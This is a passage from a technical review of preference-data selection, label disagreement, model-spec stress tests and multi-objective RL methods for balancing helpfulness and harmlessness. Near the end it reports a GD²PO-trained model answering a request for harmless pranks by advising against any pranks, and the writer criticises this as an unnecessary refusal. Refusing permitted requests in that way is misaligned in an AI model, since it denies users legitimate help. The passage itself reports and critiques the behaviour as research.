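Influence can also help choose what to label next. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes UGDA, which filters the responses that a policy writes during RLHF. It first keeps the half on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, then keeps the half of those with the highest influence on a validation set. GPT-4 rates this quarter from 1 to 5, and the developer retrains the reward models on the ratings and then the policy on the new rewards.

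UGDA calculates a response's influence without needing a label. It compares the update that training on the response would cause with the validation gradient, and adds up the similarity over several checkpoints, without inverting a Hessian.

With reward models based on Gemma-2B, the resulting policy scored 0.83 on helpfulness and 0.80 on harmlessness, according to a larger reward model. Retraining the reward models on a random quarter of the responses gave scores of 0.69 and 0.61. However, UGDA had information that random selection lacked, because the validation examples came from the helpful and harmless test sets. On Arena-Hard, a separate instruction-following benchmark, UGDA's lead was smaller, 13.6 to 11.8.

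UGDA calculates separate influence scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but then merges them. The method as described takes the larger score, while the experiments use the average, and this makes a big difference when the objectives conflict. Suppose one response scores 0.6 on helpfulness and −0.6 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.1 on both. Taking the larger score selects the first response, despite its negative harmlessness score, while averaging selects the second. GPT-4 then gives a single rating that covers correctness, helpfulness and harmfulness, so the new label doesn't record the conflict either.

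Keeping the responses with the highest influence may also be wrong for safety. If the reward models overrate a dangerous reply, the developer urgently needs to correct its score. But training on that reply would move the policy away from the good validation replies, so its influence would probably be low and UGDA could discard it.

### Safety lost to harmless-looking examples

A model can also lose safety while training on data unrelated to safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible by scoring each one on the length of its gradient alone, with no validation set. They then fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe response to harmful requests.

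| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Those with the longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Those with gradients of middling length | 5.8% | 4.9% |

All three sets are the same size, so the amount of training can't explain the differences. In a longer test, Qwen2.5 learned four tasks in a row. Its average rate of unsafe responses was 36.7% with ordinary training, 31.1% with random selection and 10.2% with middling gradients. Training took about 1.5 times as long.

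Clipping, a standard technique that limits the size of each update, reduced the rate only to 31.2%. This is good evidence that the problem depends on which examples the model trains on, not just on some updates being too large.

Short answers seem to explain this, though. The examples with the longest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those in the middle, and many were classification tasks or questions with a short factual answer. An aligned model tends to write at length, so a one-word answer is very improbable and produces a large correction during training. The researchers argue that such corrections partly undo alignment training and move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. If so, rewriting the short answers as full sentences might protect safety as effectively as deleting them, without requiring new safety labels.

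A search for conflicting pairs would never flag a one-word answer to a classification question, because no one would call the answer unsafe or say that a safer reply existed. The examples that reduce safety may therefore be quite different from those on which helpfulness and harmlessness visibly conflict.

### Preference pairs that cost general ability

Preference training can also damage abilities such as mathematics and coding. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) try to predict which preference pairs cause this damage, using three features that take at most one forward pass of the model to calculate. Their method, BALIGN, adds the features into a risk score and keeps the pairs with the lowest risk.

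BALIGN estimates a preference pair's risk from the difference in length between the two responses, how much vocabulary the pair shares with a sample of general benchmark questions, and the reference margin. The reference margin is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, measured before preference training. A large margin in either direction counts as risky, but for Llama-3.1-8B, a margin of 0.8 adds 0.6 to the risk before rescaling, while a margin of −0.8 adds only 0.2. BALIGN therefore mostly avoids pairs whose preferred response is already much more likely under the model. DPO alone doesn't avoid them, because it gives every pair the same starting weight.

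Kim and colleagues divided Anthropic's data into five equal groups to test the margin on its own. Training on the lowest-risk group lowered Llama's general ability by 0.08 points and raised its preference accuracy by 3.33 points. Training on the highest-risk group lowered general ability by 3.48 points and raised preference accuracy by only 1.75 points.

They then compared BALIGN with other ways to choose 5% of the pairs, including preference divergence and Selective DPO. Selective DPO, from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), keeps the pairs that are easiest for a model to learn. The table gives changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, with separate training runs for helpfulness and harmlessness.

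| Pairs used | General ability lost (helpfulness run) | Helpfulness accuracy gained | General ability lost (harmlessness run) | Harmlessness accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Preference divergence | 4.19 | 4.61 | 3.26 | 9.72 |
| Selective DPO | 5.18 | 5.64 | 5.41 | 10.53 |
| BALIGN | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

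Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided most of the loss in general ability, so much of the damage from the full dataset comes from training for longer. On harmlessness, BALIGN protected general ability hardly any better than random choice did. But Selective DPO used equally few pairs and reduced general ability about as much as training on the full dataset did, so the choice of pairs also matters.

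These accuracies measure how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, and a model can improve on this without writing better replies. The study also doesn't report how helpfulness training affected harmlessness, or the reverse. The researchers had already trained both kinds of model and had both test sets, so testing each model on the other test set would have taken little extra work and shown whether the pairs that damage general ability also damage safety.

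### Hard examples are not always valuable

Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO learns more from easier examples than from the ones it finds hardest. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other, and repeated this with three random splits. A high loss means that a model trained on other pairs still prefers the response that the label rejects.

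Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. In another dataset, the hardest 40% of pairs still hurt performance after their labels were flipped, which suggests that mistaken labels weren't the cause. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs were beyond the models' ability. In support of this, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

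*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends selecting hard pairs, but in a different sense of "hard". It describes them as boundary cases where the model can barely tell the winner from the loser. The two recommendations may be compatible, because a developer could keep these near-ties and drop the pairs that the model gets badly wrong. A pair with a gap of zero has a DPO loss of 0.69, whereas a pair that the model gets wrong by a gap of 2 has a loss of 2.13.

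Dropping those pairs is risky when a dataset has two objectives. If only a few pairs in a large dataset concern harmlessness, a model trained mostly on the others could get them badly wrong, as Anthropic's helpfulness-only reward model did. Selective DPO would then remove the harmlessness pairs as too difficult.

The method also needs an example's label to measure its difficulty, so a developer can use it to decide which examples to leave out of training only after buying their labels.

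### From valued examples to new prompts

If a developer has valued every existing pair and found some that improve both objectives, the natural next step is to buy labels for similar prompts. This assumes that similar prompts have similar values.

One weakness of this assumption is that a pair's value depends on its label. If the policy has no preference between two responses, switching the label turns a value of 0.5 into −0.5. If a new pair is otherwise identical to one with a value of 0.5 but has only an 80% chance of getting the same label, its expected value is 0.3. At a 60% chance, it is 0.1. Scores based on expected gradients, like the one in OGC-DPO, at least estimate the label first.

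An example's value also depends on what else is in the dataset. The first good reply to an unusual kind of request may be worth a lot, and the hundredth almost nothing. If a dataset contains two copies of an important pair, the leave-one-out value of each may be close to zero, because removing one copy leaves the other.

Prompts that look alike may also need opposite treatment. "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "Which cleaning products should I mix to make a toxic gas?" share most of their words, but a detailed answer to the first improves both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a detailed answer to the second does serious harm.

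The evidence on transfer is mixed. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that scores calculated with one type of evaluation question carried over reasonably well to other types, while Min and colleagues found that using a validation set from another dataset made detection much worse. But both groups changed only the validation questions and kept the training examples the same, and a developer who wants to buy labels needs to know what happens when the training examples change.

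The developer can easily check this without buying anything by hiding the labels of a tenth of the existing pairs, predicting each pair's two values from its nearest neighbours, and comparing the predictions with the values calculated from the real labels. If the predictions are no more accurate than the average for the same category of harm, the developer may as well sample at random within categories.

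Valuation might also improve new labels by changing how people label, which requires no assumption about similar prompts. Min and colleagues simulated an expert who could label only a few hundred pairs and a non-expert who labelled 8,218. The two gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers used each non-expert label's influence on the expert's pairs to separate the better labels from the worse ones, then worked out which weights would explain the split. Adopting those weights raised the non-expert's agreement with the expert by 15.8%. Real workers would be harder to correct than this simulated non-expert, which was a formula with four weights, but a developer could use the same approach to find, for example, that its workers give flat refusals too much credit.

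No study seems to have valued examples separately for helpfulness and harmlessness and then used those values to decide which new labels to collect. UGDA comes closest, but it combines the two values before selecting data. Computing time isn't much of an obstacle. In Min and colleagues' tests, processing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, but once those were stored, calculating every pair's influence on a validation set took 92 seconds.

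## Missing data, noisy labels, unclear rules and real trade-offs

A developer who has found the examples behind a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness still has to work out why they conflict. The conflict has at least four possible causes, which need different remedies.

- The data may be missing something. The models may have seen too few labels on similar requests, which calls for more labels. Or nobody may have written a response that does well on both objectives, as in Anthropic's early harmlessness data, which calls for new responses.
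- The labels may be noisy. People misread responses or answer carelessly, and would answer differently if asked again. Repeated labels on the same pair average this out.
- The rule may be unclear. People read the responses carefully but interpret the labelling guideline differently, so the developer needs a better guideline.
- The trade-off may be real. People agree on which response is more helpful and agree that the other one is safer. Someone then has to decide how much each objective counts.

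Collecting more labels reduces noise, but it wastes money when the labellers disagree because the rule is unclear. If each label is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent labels is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. But if half the labellers count legal trouble for the user as a harm and the other half don't, the vote will stay close to even however many people the developer asks.

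### Why people give different labels

*Diverging Preferences* looked for the causes of split votes in two datasets, MultiPref (four labellers per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). The researchers read samples of the split pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, and a pair could have more than one.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
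| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors that people missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Safety of the content | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

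Errors are the closest of these to noise, and they contributed to at most a quarter of the split pairs. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want. But they worked only from the text of the pairs and didn't ask the labellers to explain or repeat their votes, so they couldn't distinguish a careless vote for the longer response from a preference for detail. When three of the researchers sorted the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

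In MultiPref, people disagreed four times as often about how to refuse as about whether to refuse. A guideline describing a good refusal might settle many of the disagreements about how to refuse without anyone having to choose between helpfulness and safety.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compared labels with written principles, using Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They sort response pairs into three groups: consensus, where all the relevant principles favour the same response; conflict, where at least two principles favour different responses; and indifference, where no principle favours either response. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which reviews their results, notes that a large portion of the data falls under conflict or indifference, and that people disagree even on consensus pairs.

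These categories match the possible causes fairly well. A conflict between principles is a trade-off, indifference means the rules are incomplete, and a split vote when the principles agree may well be noise. But somebody still has to judge which response each principle favours, and that judgment can be as open to dispute as the original label.

### What reward models do with a split vote

Developers usually train reward models on the majority's choice and discard the other votes. *Diverging Preferences* found that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when people agreed which was better, 1.34 when people had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most people called them a tie. A policy trained on these scores learns the majority's choice almost as firmly as if everyone had agreed.

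Training on every individual label made the predicted gaps smaller, but a small gap still didn't reliably identify pairs with strongly split votes. Bradley–Terry models had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49 on this test, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers' own reward models, which predict a distribution of scores for each response, reached 0.58 to 0.65. Any conflict score calculated from ordinary reward models has the same weakness, because it treats a contested judgment about safety like a settled one.

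Using a model as the judge can also hide the disagreement. The researchers took response pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness prompts in which one response complied, the other refused, and people had disagreed about which was better. The judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Even a complete record of pairwise votes doesn't determine how far apart two responses score or how much people differ about them. Suppose each response has an average score and a spread (standard deviation) that reflects how much people differ about it. If the averages are 1 point apart and both spreads are 1, about 76% of people will prefer the response with the higher average. The figure is the same if the averages are 2 points apart and both spreads are 2. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that this ambiguity remains across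 a whole dataset of pairwise votes, because multiplying every average and every spread by the same number changes none of the predicted votes.

One remedy is to ask two more questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose 84% of people call one response acceptable and 16% call it excellent, while the figures for another are 69% and 31%. Both have the same average score, but the second has about twice the spread. The extra answers distinguish a small difference in quality from a wide difference of opinion, but they don't show why opinions differ. In the experiments, these extra labels came from reward models and AI judges.

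### People who disagree with themselves

To separate noise from lasting differences between people, a developer needs to know whether the same person would give the same label again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on this question in two existing datasets.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which one person had rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of these cases the person probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot.

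These cases show that inconsistency can be extreme, but not how common it is. The wider comparison covered 683 pairs of similar items where the same person rated both items, and the ratings differed greatly in 136 pairs (20%). But in more than half of those 136, the chatbot's replies weren't identical, so the person may have had a good reason to rate them differently.

The second dataset comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at how each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. Their inconsistency ratio is

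variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

If a person's ratings of five self-harm prompts have a variance of 600, and random sets of five of their ratings have an average variance of 800, the ratio of the two is 0.75. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary about as much as a random set of their ratings. Most people's ratios were below 1.

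People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people above it. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing panels of five people and counting a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". They report that filtering out the inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Three features of the study help explain why so many verdicts changed. The people removed were more lenient, so removing them pushed the votes towards "harmful". Li and colleagues had also chosen borderline prompts, with 64% from the middle three of their 11 levels of harm. Finally, a small shift in opinion can change a small panel's verdict. If the share of people who call a prompt harmful rises from 45% to 55%, the chance that a panel of five calls it harmful rises from 41% to 59%, so the more likely verdict changes from "not harmful"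 to "harmful". Far fewer verdicts would probably change in a dataset with more clear-cut prompts.

The 18.6% may also overstate the effect it is meant to measure. In the appendix, the verdict changes on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels contain only people below the median ratio, and on 11 when they contain only people above it. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine the two. The simulation also removes half the raters, not just a few unreliable ones.

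A more basic problem is that the ratio may penalise careful judgment. PluriHarms contains mild and extreme requests on similar themes. Someone who gives 5 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but gets a higher ratio than someone who gives 90 to everything about self-harm and 10 to everything about copyright. The apparently consistent people may therefore be stricter because they react to the topic. In that case, removing the others would be a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering produces a better reward model.

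PluriHarms interprets the disagreement in its data as mainly a difference in values. In one of its models, people's backgrounds and psychological traits, including interactions between them, explained only 7% of the variation in ratings. But safety models adapted to individuals predicted those individuals' ratings better, which wouldn't happen if the differences between people were pure noise. Differences in values probably explain some of the ratings and noise explains others, but we can't tell how many without repeated prompts in the dataset.

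Asking people to label some items a second time is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. If five people each label 2,000 items at 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Repeats would catch carelessness but not differences in interpretation. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would look reliable because each labels consistently.

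### Using disagreement to find gaps in written rules

The closest evidence that disagreement can reveal unclear rules comes from AI models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave.

They started with a list of 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation and responsible creativity, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. They also created versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. This produced over 410,000 requests, including a set of about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

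Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a seven-point scale for each value, from strongly opposing it to strongly favouring it, and scored every answer on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divides the models more. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the disagreement score is 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

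To see whether this pointed to problems in the rules, three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The table shows the majority verdicts on 1,000 requests of each kind, counting unclear cases as failures.

| Requests | All five comply | Some comply | None complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
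| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

If the rules are clear and five models give very different answers, at least one answer should comply. When none does, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. In a further sample, the share of requests where no answer complied rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found that the rules did contradict each other. For example, when a risky request might have come from a legitimate researcher, refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering broke the safety rules.

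This is good evidence that disagreement between models carries information about the rules, but the signal is very imprecise. On 77% of the high-disagreement requests, the judges found that some OpenAI models complied with the rules and others didn't. In those cases the rules apparently did separate good answers from bad ones, so the models need better training. A developer who rewrote the rules wherever the models disagreed would mostly be changing rules that weren't the problem.

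On another 17.9%, all five models complied with the rules despite answering very differently. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to help build a gun, but only some offered other ways to stay safe. The judges found no basis in the rules for rating those answers higher, so this is a gap too.

The judges also disagreed about how the rules applied. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of the answers and the other two with about 36% each, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. At the highest levels of disagreement, no model complied on 9.7% of requests by majority verdict, but the figure was 49.4% if an objection from any one judge counted as a failure.

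Measuring disagreement between models can also miss problems. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, even though the Model Spec has a rule that they should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, their disagreement score did not reveal the conflict between this rule and the rule on accuracy.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) therefore examine the text of the rules directly. They divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had Claude Opus 5 look for contradictions. For each contradiction, the model had to describe a specific situation, explain why no answer could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

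This produced 13 candidate contradictions for $55.62, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer's software asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids comments on a translation meant for software, and another requires pointing out false premises. When the researchers dropped the demand for proof, the model reported 221 contradictions, of which only three were real.

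One of the five confirmed contradictions is doubtful, because one rule only permits polite reassurance and the other forbids flattery, so a model could satisfy both by answering honestly. The study can't show how many contradictions it missed, and it didn't check whether the models in the stress test disagreed on the ones it found. But reading the rules this way costs about $11 per confirmed contradiction, less than labelling a dozen pairs, so a developer should probably do it first.

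### What happens when the rule gets clearer

If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested this on three categories: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations, once with a paragraph defining the category and once with a detailed document that covered exceptions and borderline cases. The harassment document was more than 300 lines long.

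With the short definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations about whether the user intended harassment. With the long one, they disagreed in 0.4. The improvement was much smaller where the short definition was already fairly clear. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

Disagreement may have fallen partly because the long definitions exclude more conversations, and two models that almost never flag anything will almost always agree. As few as 16 conversations in the sample counted as harassment under the long definition. Still, much of the original disagreement was clearly about the rule, not the conversations.

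Berlin and Swanda then checked some of the remaining disagreements by hand. Most were ambiguous, and each model cited a different part of the same document. A person could settle them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. That is close to deciding how much helpfulness to give up for safety, so a clearer description of harassment no longer helps.

It is less certain that people would benefit as much. Using the long definition of non-violent crime, three people failed to agree on 30.1% of items from a safety benchmark, compared with 8.4% for three models. The experiment didn't give people the short definition for comparison. The long definition may be too long for a person to keep in mind, in which case a developer with human labellers should add a few well-chosen rulings.

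Models' labels are noisy too. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had the same model apply the same principles more than once. The model gave the same answer 87.0% of the time on whether a principle was relevant, and 80.5% of the time on which response the principle favoured. Different models disagreed with each other more than a single model disagreed with itself, so much of their disagreement came from how they interpreted the principles.

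### Ten people, one pair

The evidence suggests a way to tell the causes apart, though nobody has tested it and the votes below are invented. Suppose a user's elderly father keeps driving although his eyesight has failed, and the user asks how to secretly disable his car. Reply A explains how to disconnect the battery. Reply B just refuses to help with tampering. A conflict score has flagged the pair. The guideline defines the more harmless reply only as "the one less likely to cause harm".

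Ten people compare two replies, A and B, and choose the more helpful one and the more harmless one. A week later they label the same pair again, hidden among other work. The developer then adds a sentence to the guideline explaining what counts as harm, and they label the pair a third time. Nine of the ten call A more helpful every time, so the table shows only the votes on harmlessness, with votes for A first.

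| Likely cause | First vote | People who changed their vote on the repeat | Vote under the new guideline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | 9–1 | 0 | 9–1 | Label more pairs of this kind |
| Noise | 5–5 | 4 | 5–5 | Collect repeated labels, or drop the pair if it is a tie |
| Unclear rule | 5–5 | 0 | 9–1 | Keep the new guideline and relabel similar pairs |
| Unclear rule hiding a trade-off | 5–5 | 0 | 1–9 | Keep the new guideline and set priorities |
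| Lasting difference in values | 5–5 | 0 | 5–5 | Decide how to treat people who disagree |
| Real trade-off | 1–9 | 0 | 1–9 | Look for a better reply, then set priorities |

If people agree that response A is both more helpful and more harmless, the objectives don't conflict on this pair. The models that produced the conflict score were wrong, perhaps because they were all trained on too few similar requests, and more labels on such requests should help.

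An even split can't be interpreted without the repeat vote. If everyone is guessing, about half will change their votes. If nobody changes, they probably have settled views, which could come from different values or different readings of the guideline. The new guideline helps to tell these two causes apart, because clearer wording should reduce differences in reading.

Chance can produce the same patterns. Ten people voting at random will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and 9–1 or more unevenly about 2% of the time. If each person has a steady 70% chance of choosing A and votes independently each time, the number choosing A will jump from five or fewer to nine or more in about 2% of cases, or roughly 20 false alarms in 1,000 pairs. A second group that keeps the old guideline throughout would show how often votes shift when the rule doesn't change.

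The developer also has to be honest that the wording of the new sentence can decide the outcome. "Count accidents that a reply could prevent" would probably move the votes to A, while "Never help anyone tamper with another person's property" would move them to B. Both sentences are clear and would end the disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects to refining rules until disagreement disappears, because this treats reasonable differences as noise and then presents one moral reading as neutral rule-following. A more united vote shows that the old guideline was unclear, but the new one may still be wrong.

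People are only comparing A with B, so these votes can't show that the pair needs a new response. The developer should also ask whether either reply is acceptable and, if most people say no, commission a third. Reply C might explain how to ask the father's doctor or the licensing authority for a driving assessment. If people find C more helpful and more harmless than both A and B, the developer can train on C instead of choosing between A and B. Any diagnosis of a trade-off is therefore provisional, though it becomes more convincing as more attempts to write a better reply fail.

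Diagnosing one flagged pair takes three rounds, with ten people in each round labeling it for two objectives. That is 60 labels, or $60 at $1 each. Diagnosing 300 flagged pairs would cost $18,000. Diagnosing a random 50 of them would cost $3,000 and show roughly which causes are common, which is enough to decide whether to spend the main budget on labels, responses or the guideline.

### Whether one score can separate the causes

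Four rows of the table start with the same votes, 9–1 for A on helpfulness and 5–5 on harmlessness. Any formula based only on those votes gives all four pairs the same score, so no threshold can separate them, even though one needs repeated labels, two need a new guideline and the other needs a decision about differing values.

Model-based scores have the same limitation. Gradient conflict may just mean that training has reached a Pareto-critical point, and policy–reward conflict doesn't show which model is wrong. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores can help find contested responses, but a wide spread could come from careless labels, an ambiguous guideline or a real difference in values.

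To find the cause of a conflict, the developer has to ask the same people again, rewrite the rule or add a response, and then see whether the conflict changes. A conflict score can help the developer choose where to try this. But a developer who automatically buys labels for the highest-scoring pairs will also pay for labels on pairs that need a clearer rule, a better response or a decision about priorities.

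## Sending human review and training compute to conflicting prompts

Like labels, reviewers' time and compute for reinforcement learning are limited, and a developer might give more of both to prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A conflict score that helps a developer choose which prompts to label won't necessarily help with this. Extra compute is useful only if the policy can already produce a better response, and human review is worth the time only if a cheaper AI annotator would have got the answer wrong.

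### How a group of rollouts becomes an update

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several rollouts for the same prompt. It computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every rollout gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, even though generating and scoring it used compute.

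With two objectives, the simplest approach is to add the rewards before calculating the advantages, but *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose a prompt gets two rollouts, and each can pass or fail two tests. If one rollout fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other passes one test or both. GDPO calculates advantages for each reward separately and then adds them, which gives ±0.71 if the other rollout passes one test and ±1.41 if it passes both. Over five training runs, a small model learning to use software tools made better calls and formatted them better with GDPO than with GRPO.

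GDPO doesn't stop opposite advantages from cancelling, though. In another of the paper's examples, two of three rollouts pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. Every rollout has a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. This is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

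Separate scaling can even make safety training worse. Suppose a group contains only the two replies to the request for a senator's home address. Declining scores about 10 points lower on helpfulness but about 45 points higher on harmlessness, so GRPO moves the policy towards declining. GDPO rescales each reward within the group, which discards the size of the gaps, as PACS does. The advantages then cancel, and the group provides no training signal on whether to give out the address unless the developer puts more weight on harmlessness.

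### Filtering out conflicting rollouts

In June 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, proposed removing conflicting rollouts before adding up the advantages. Suppose a rollout has an advantage of +1.0 on helpfulness and −0.8 on harmlessness. The sum is 0.2, the same as for a rollout with +0.1 on both. GD²PO tells them apart with a consistency ratio:

|sum of the weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values

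The conflicting rollout gets 0.2 / 1.8, or about 0.11, and the other gets 1.

GD²PO has two alternative filters. The hard filter drops every rollout that has a positive advantage on one objective and a negative advantage on another. The ratio filter drops rollouts whose consistency ratio doesn't exceed a threshold, which was 0.8 in the helpfulness and safety experiments. At that threshold, the ratio filter keeps a rollout with opposed advantages only if one is more than nine times the size of the other, so it was only slightly more lenient than the hard filter.

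GD²PO also reduces the weight of prompts that lose many rollouts, on the grounds that the remaining ones give a noisier estimate of the right update. It multiplies each prompt's update by the share of rollouts kept. A prompt that keeps one rollout in four already contributes roughly a quarter of a normal update, and the multiplication reduces that to a sixteenth. If every rollout conflicts, as with the senator's address, the prompt contributes nothing. Doubling the weight on harmlessness wouldn't help in that case, because it would raise the consistency ratio only from 0 to 0.33.

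So GD²PO trains less on conflicting prompts, whereas OGC-DPO puts more labelling effort into them. The researchers tested GD²PO by training two models on about 51,000 general instructions, with four rollouts per prompt and equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows each model's average helpfulness and harmlessness scores across three sets of test prompts.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
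|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.17 / 6.34 | 4.87 / 5.98 |
| GDPO | 5.22 / 6.30 | 5.06 / 6.14 |
| GD²PO, hard filter | 5.27 / 6.35 | 5.16 / 6.24 |
| GD²PO, ratio filter | 5.22 / 6.34 | 5.15 / 6.19 |

The hard filter gave the highest scores on both objectives for both models. Its lead over GDPO was about 0.1 for Qwen and about 0.05 for Llama. The reward models that guided the training also produced these scores. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs for this task, so the Llama result in particular could be chance.

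Another experiment is more useful for deciding how to allocate compute. Doubling the rollouts per prompt from four to eight raised Qwen's overall average under GDPO from 5.600 to 5.698. GD²PO's filter gave about the same improvement with only four rollouts, reaching 5.703. But when both methods used eight rollouts, GD²PO's lead over GDPO shrank from 0.103 to 0.024. Perhaps the filter mainly compensates for the noise in small groups, in which case a developer with plenty of compute has little need for it.

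The trained model's replies also raise a doubt about what the scores reward. When asked for pranks to play on a neighbour, the GD²PO model advised against any pranks and suggested hosting a block party instead. The researchers praise this reply for setting the clearest boundary of those they compared, but a user who wanted a harmless prank would probably consider it an unnecessary refusal.

### Recovering comparisons from filtered rollouts

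Whether GD²PO counts a rollout as conflicting depends on which other rollouts happen to be in the group. If the three replies to the manipulation request in Vu and colleagues' experiments formed a group, they would have these advantages:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines, then offers useful advice | +1.15 | +0.04 | keeps it |
| B: bare refusal | −0.56 | +0.98 | drops it |
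| C: bare refusal | −0.59 | −1.02 | keeps it |

Training would move the policy towards A and away from C, as a developer would want. But if C had scored 0.15 points higher on harmlessness, A would have fallen below the group's average and the filter would have dropped it. The policy would then lose its only useful example because one refusal seemed slightly safer.

*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such reversals happen when a model learns to use tools. Enlarging the group from 4 to 64 rollouts changed the filter's decision on 16.2% of rollouts with two rewards and 27.1% with three. About a quarter of the rollouts that the filter discarded had exactly the correct tool calls.

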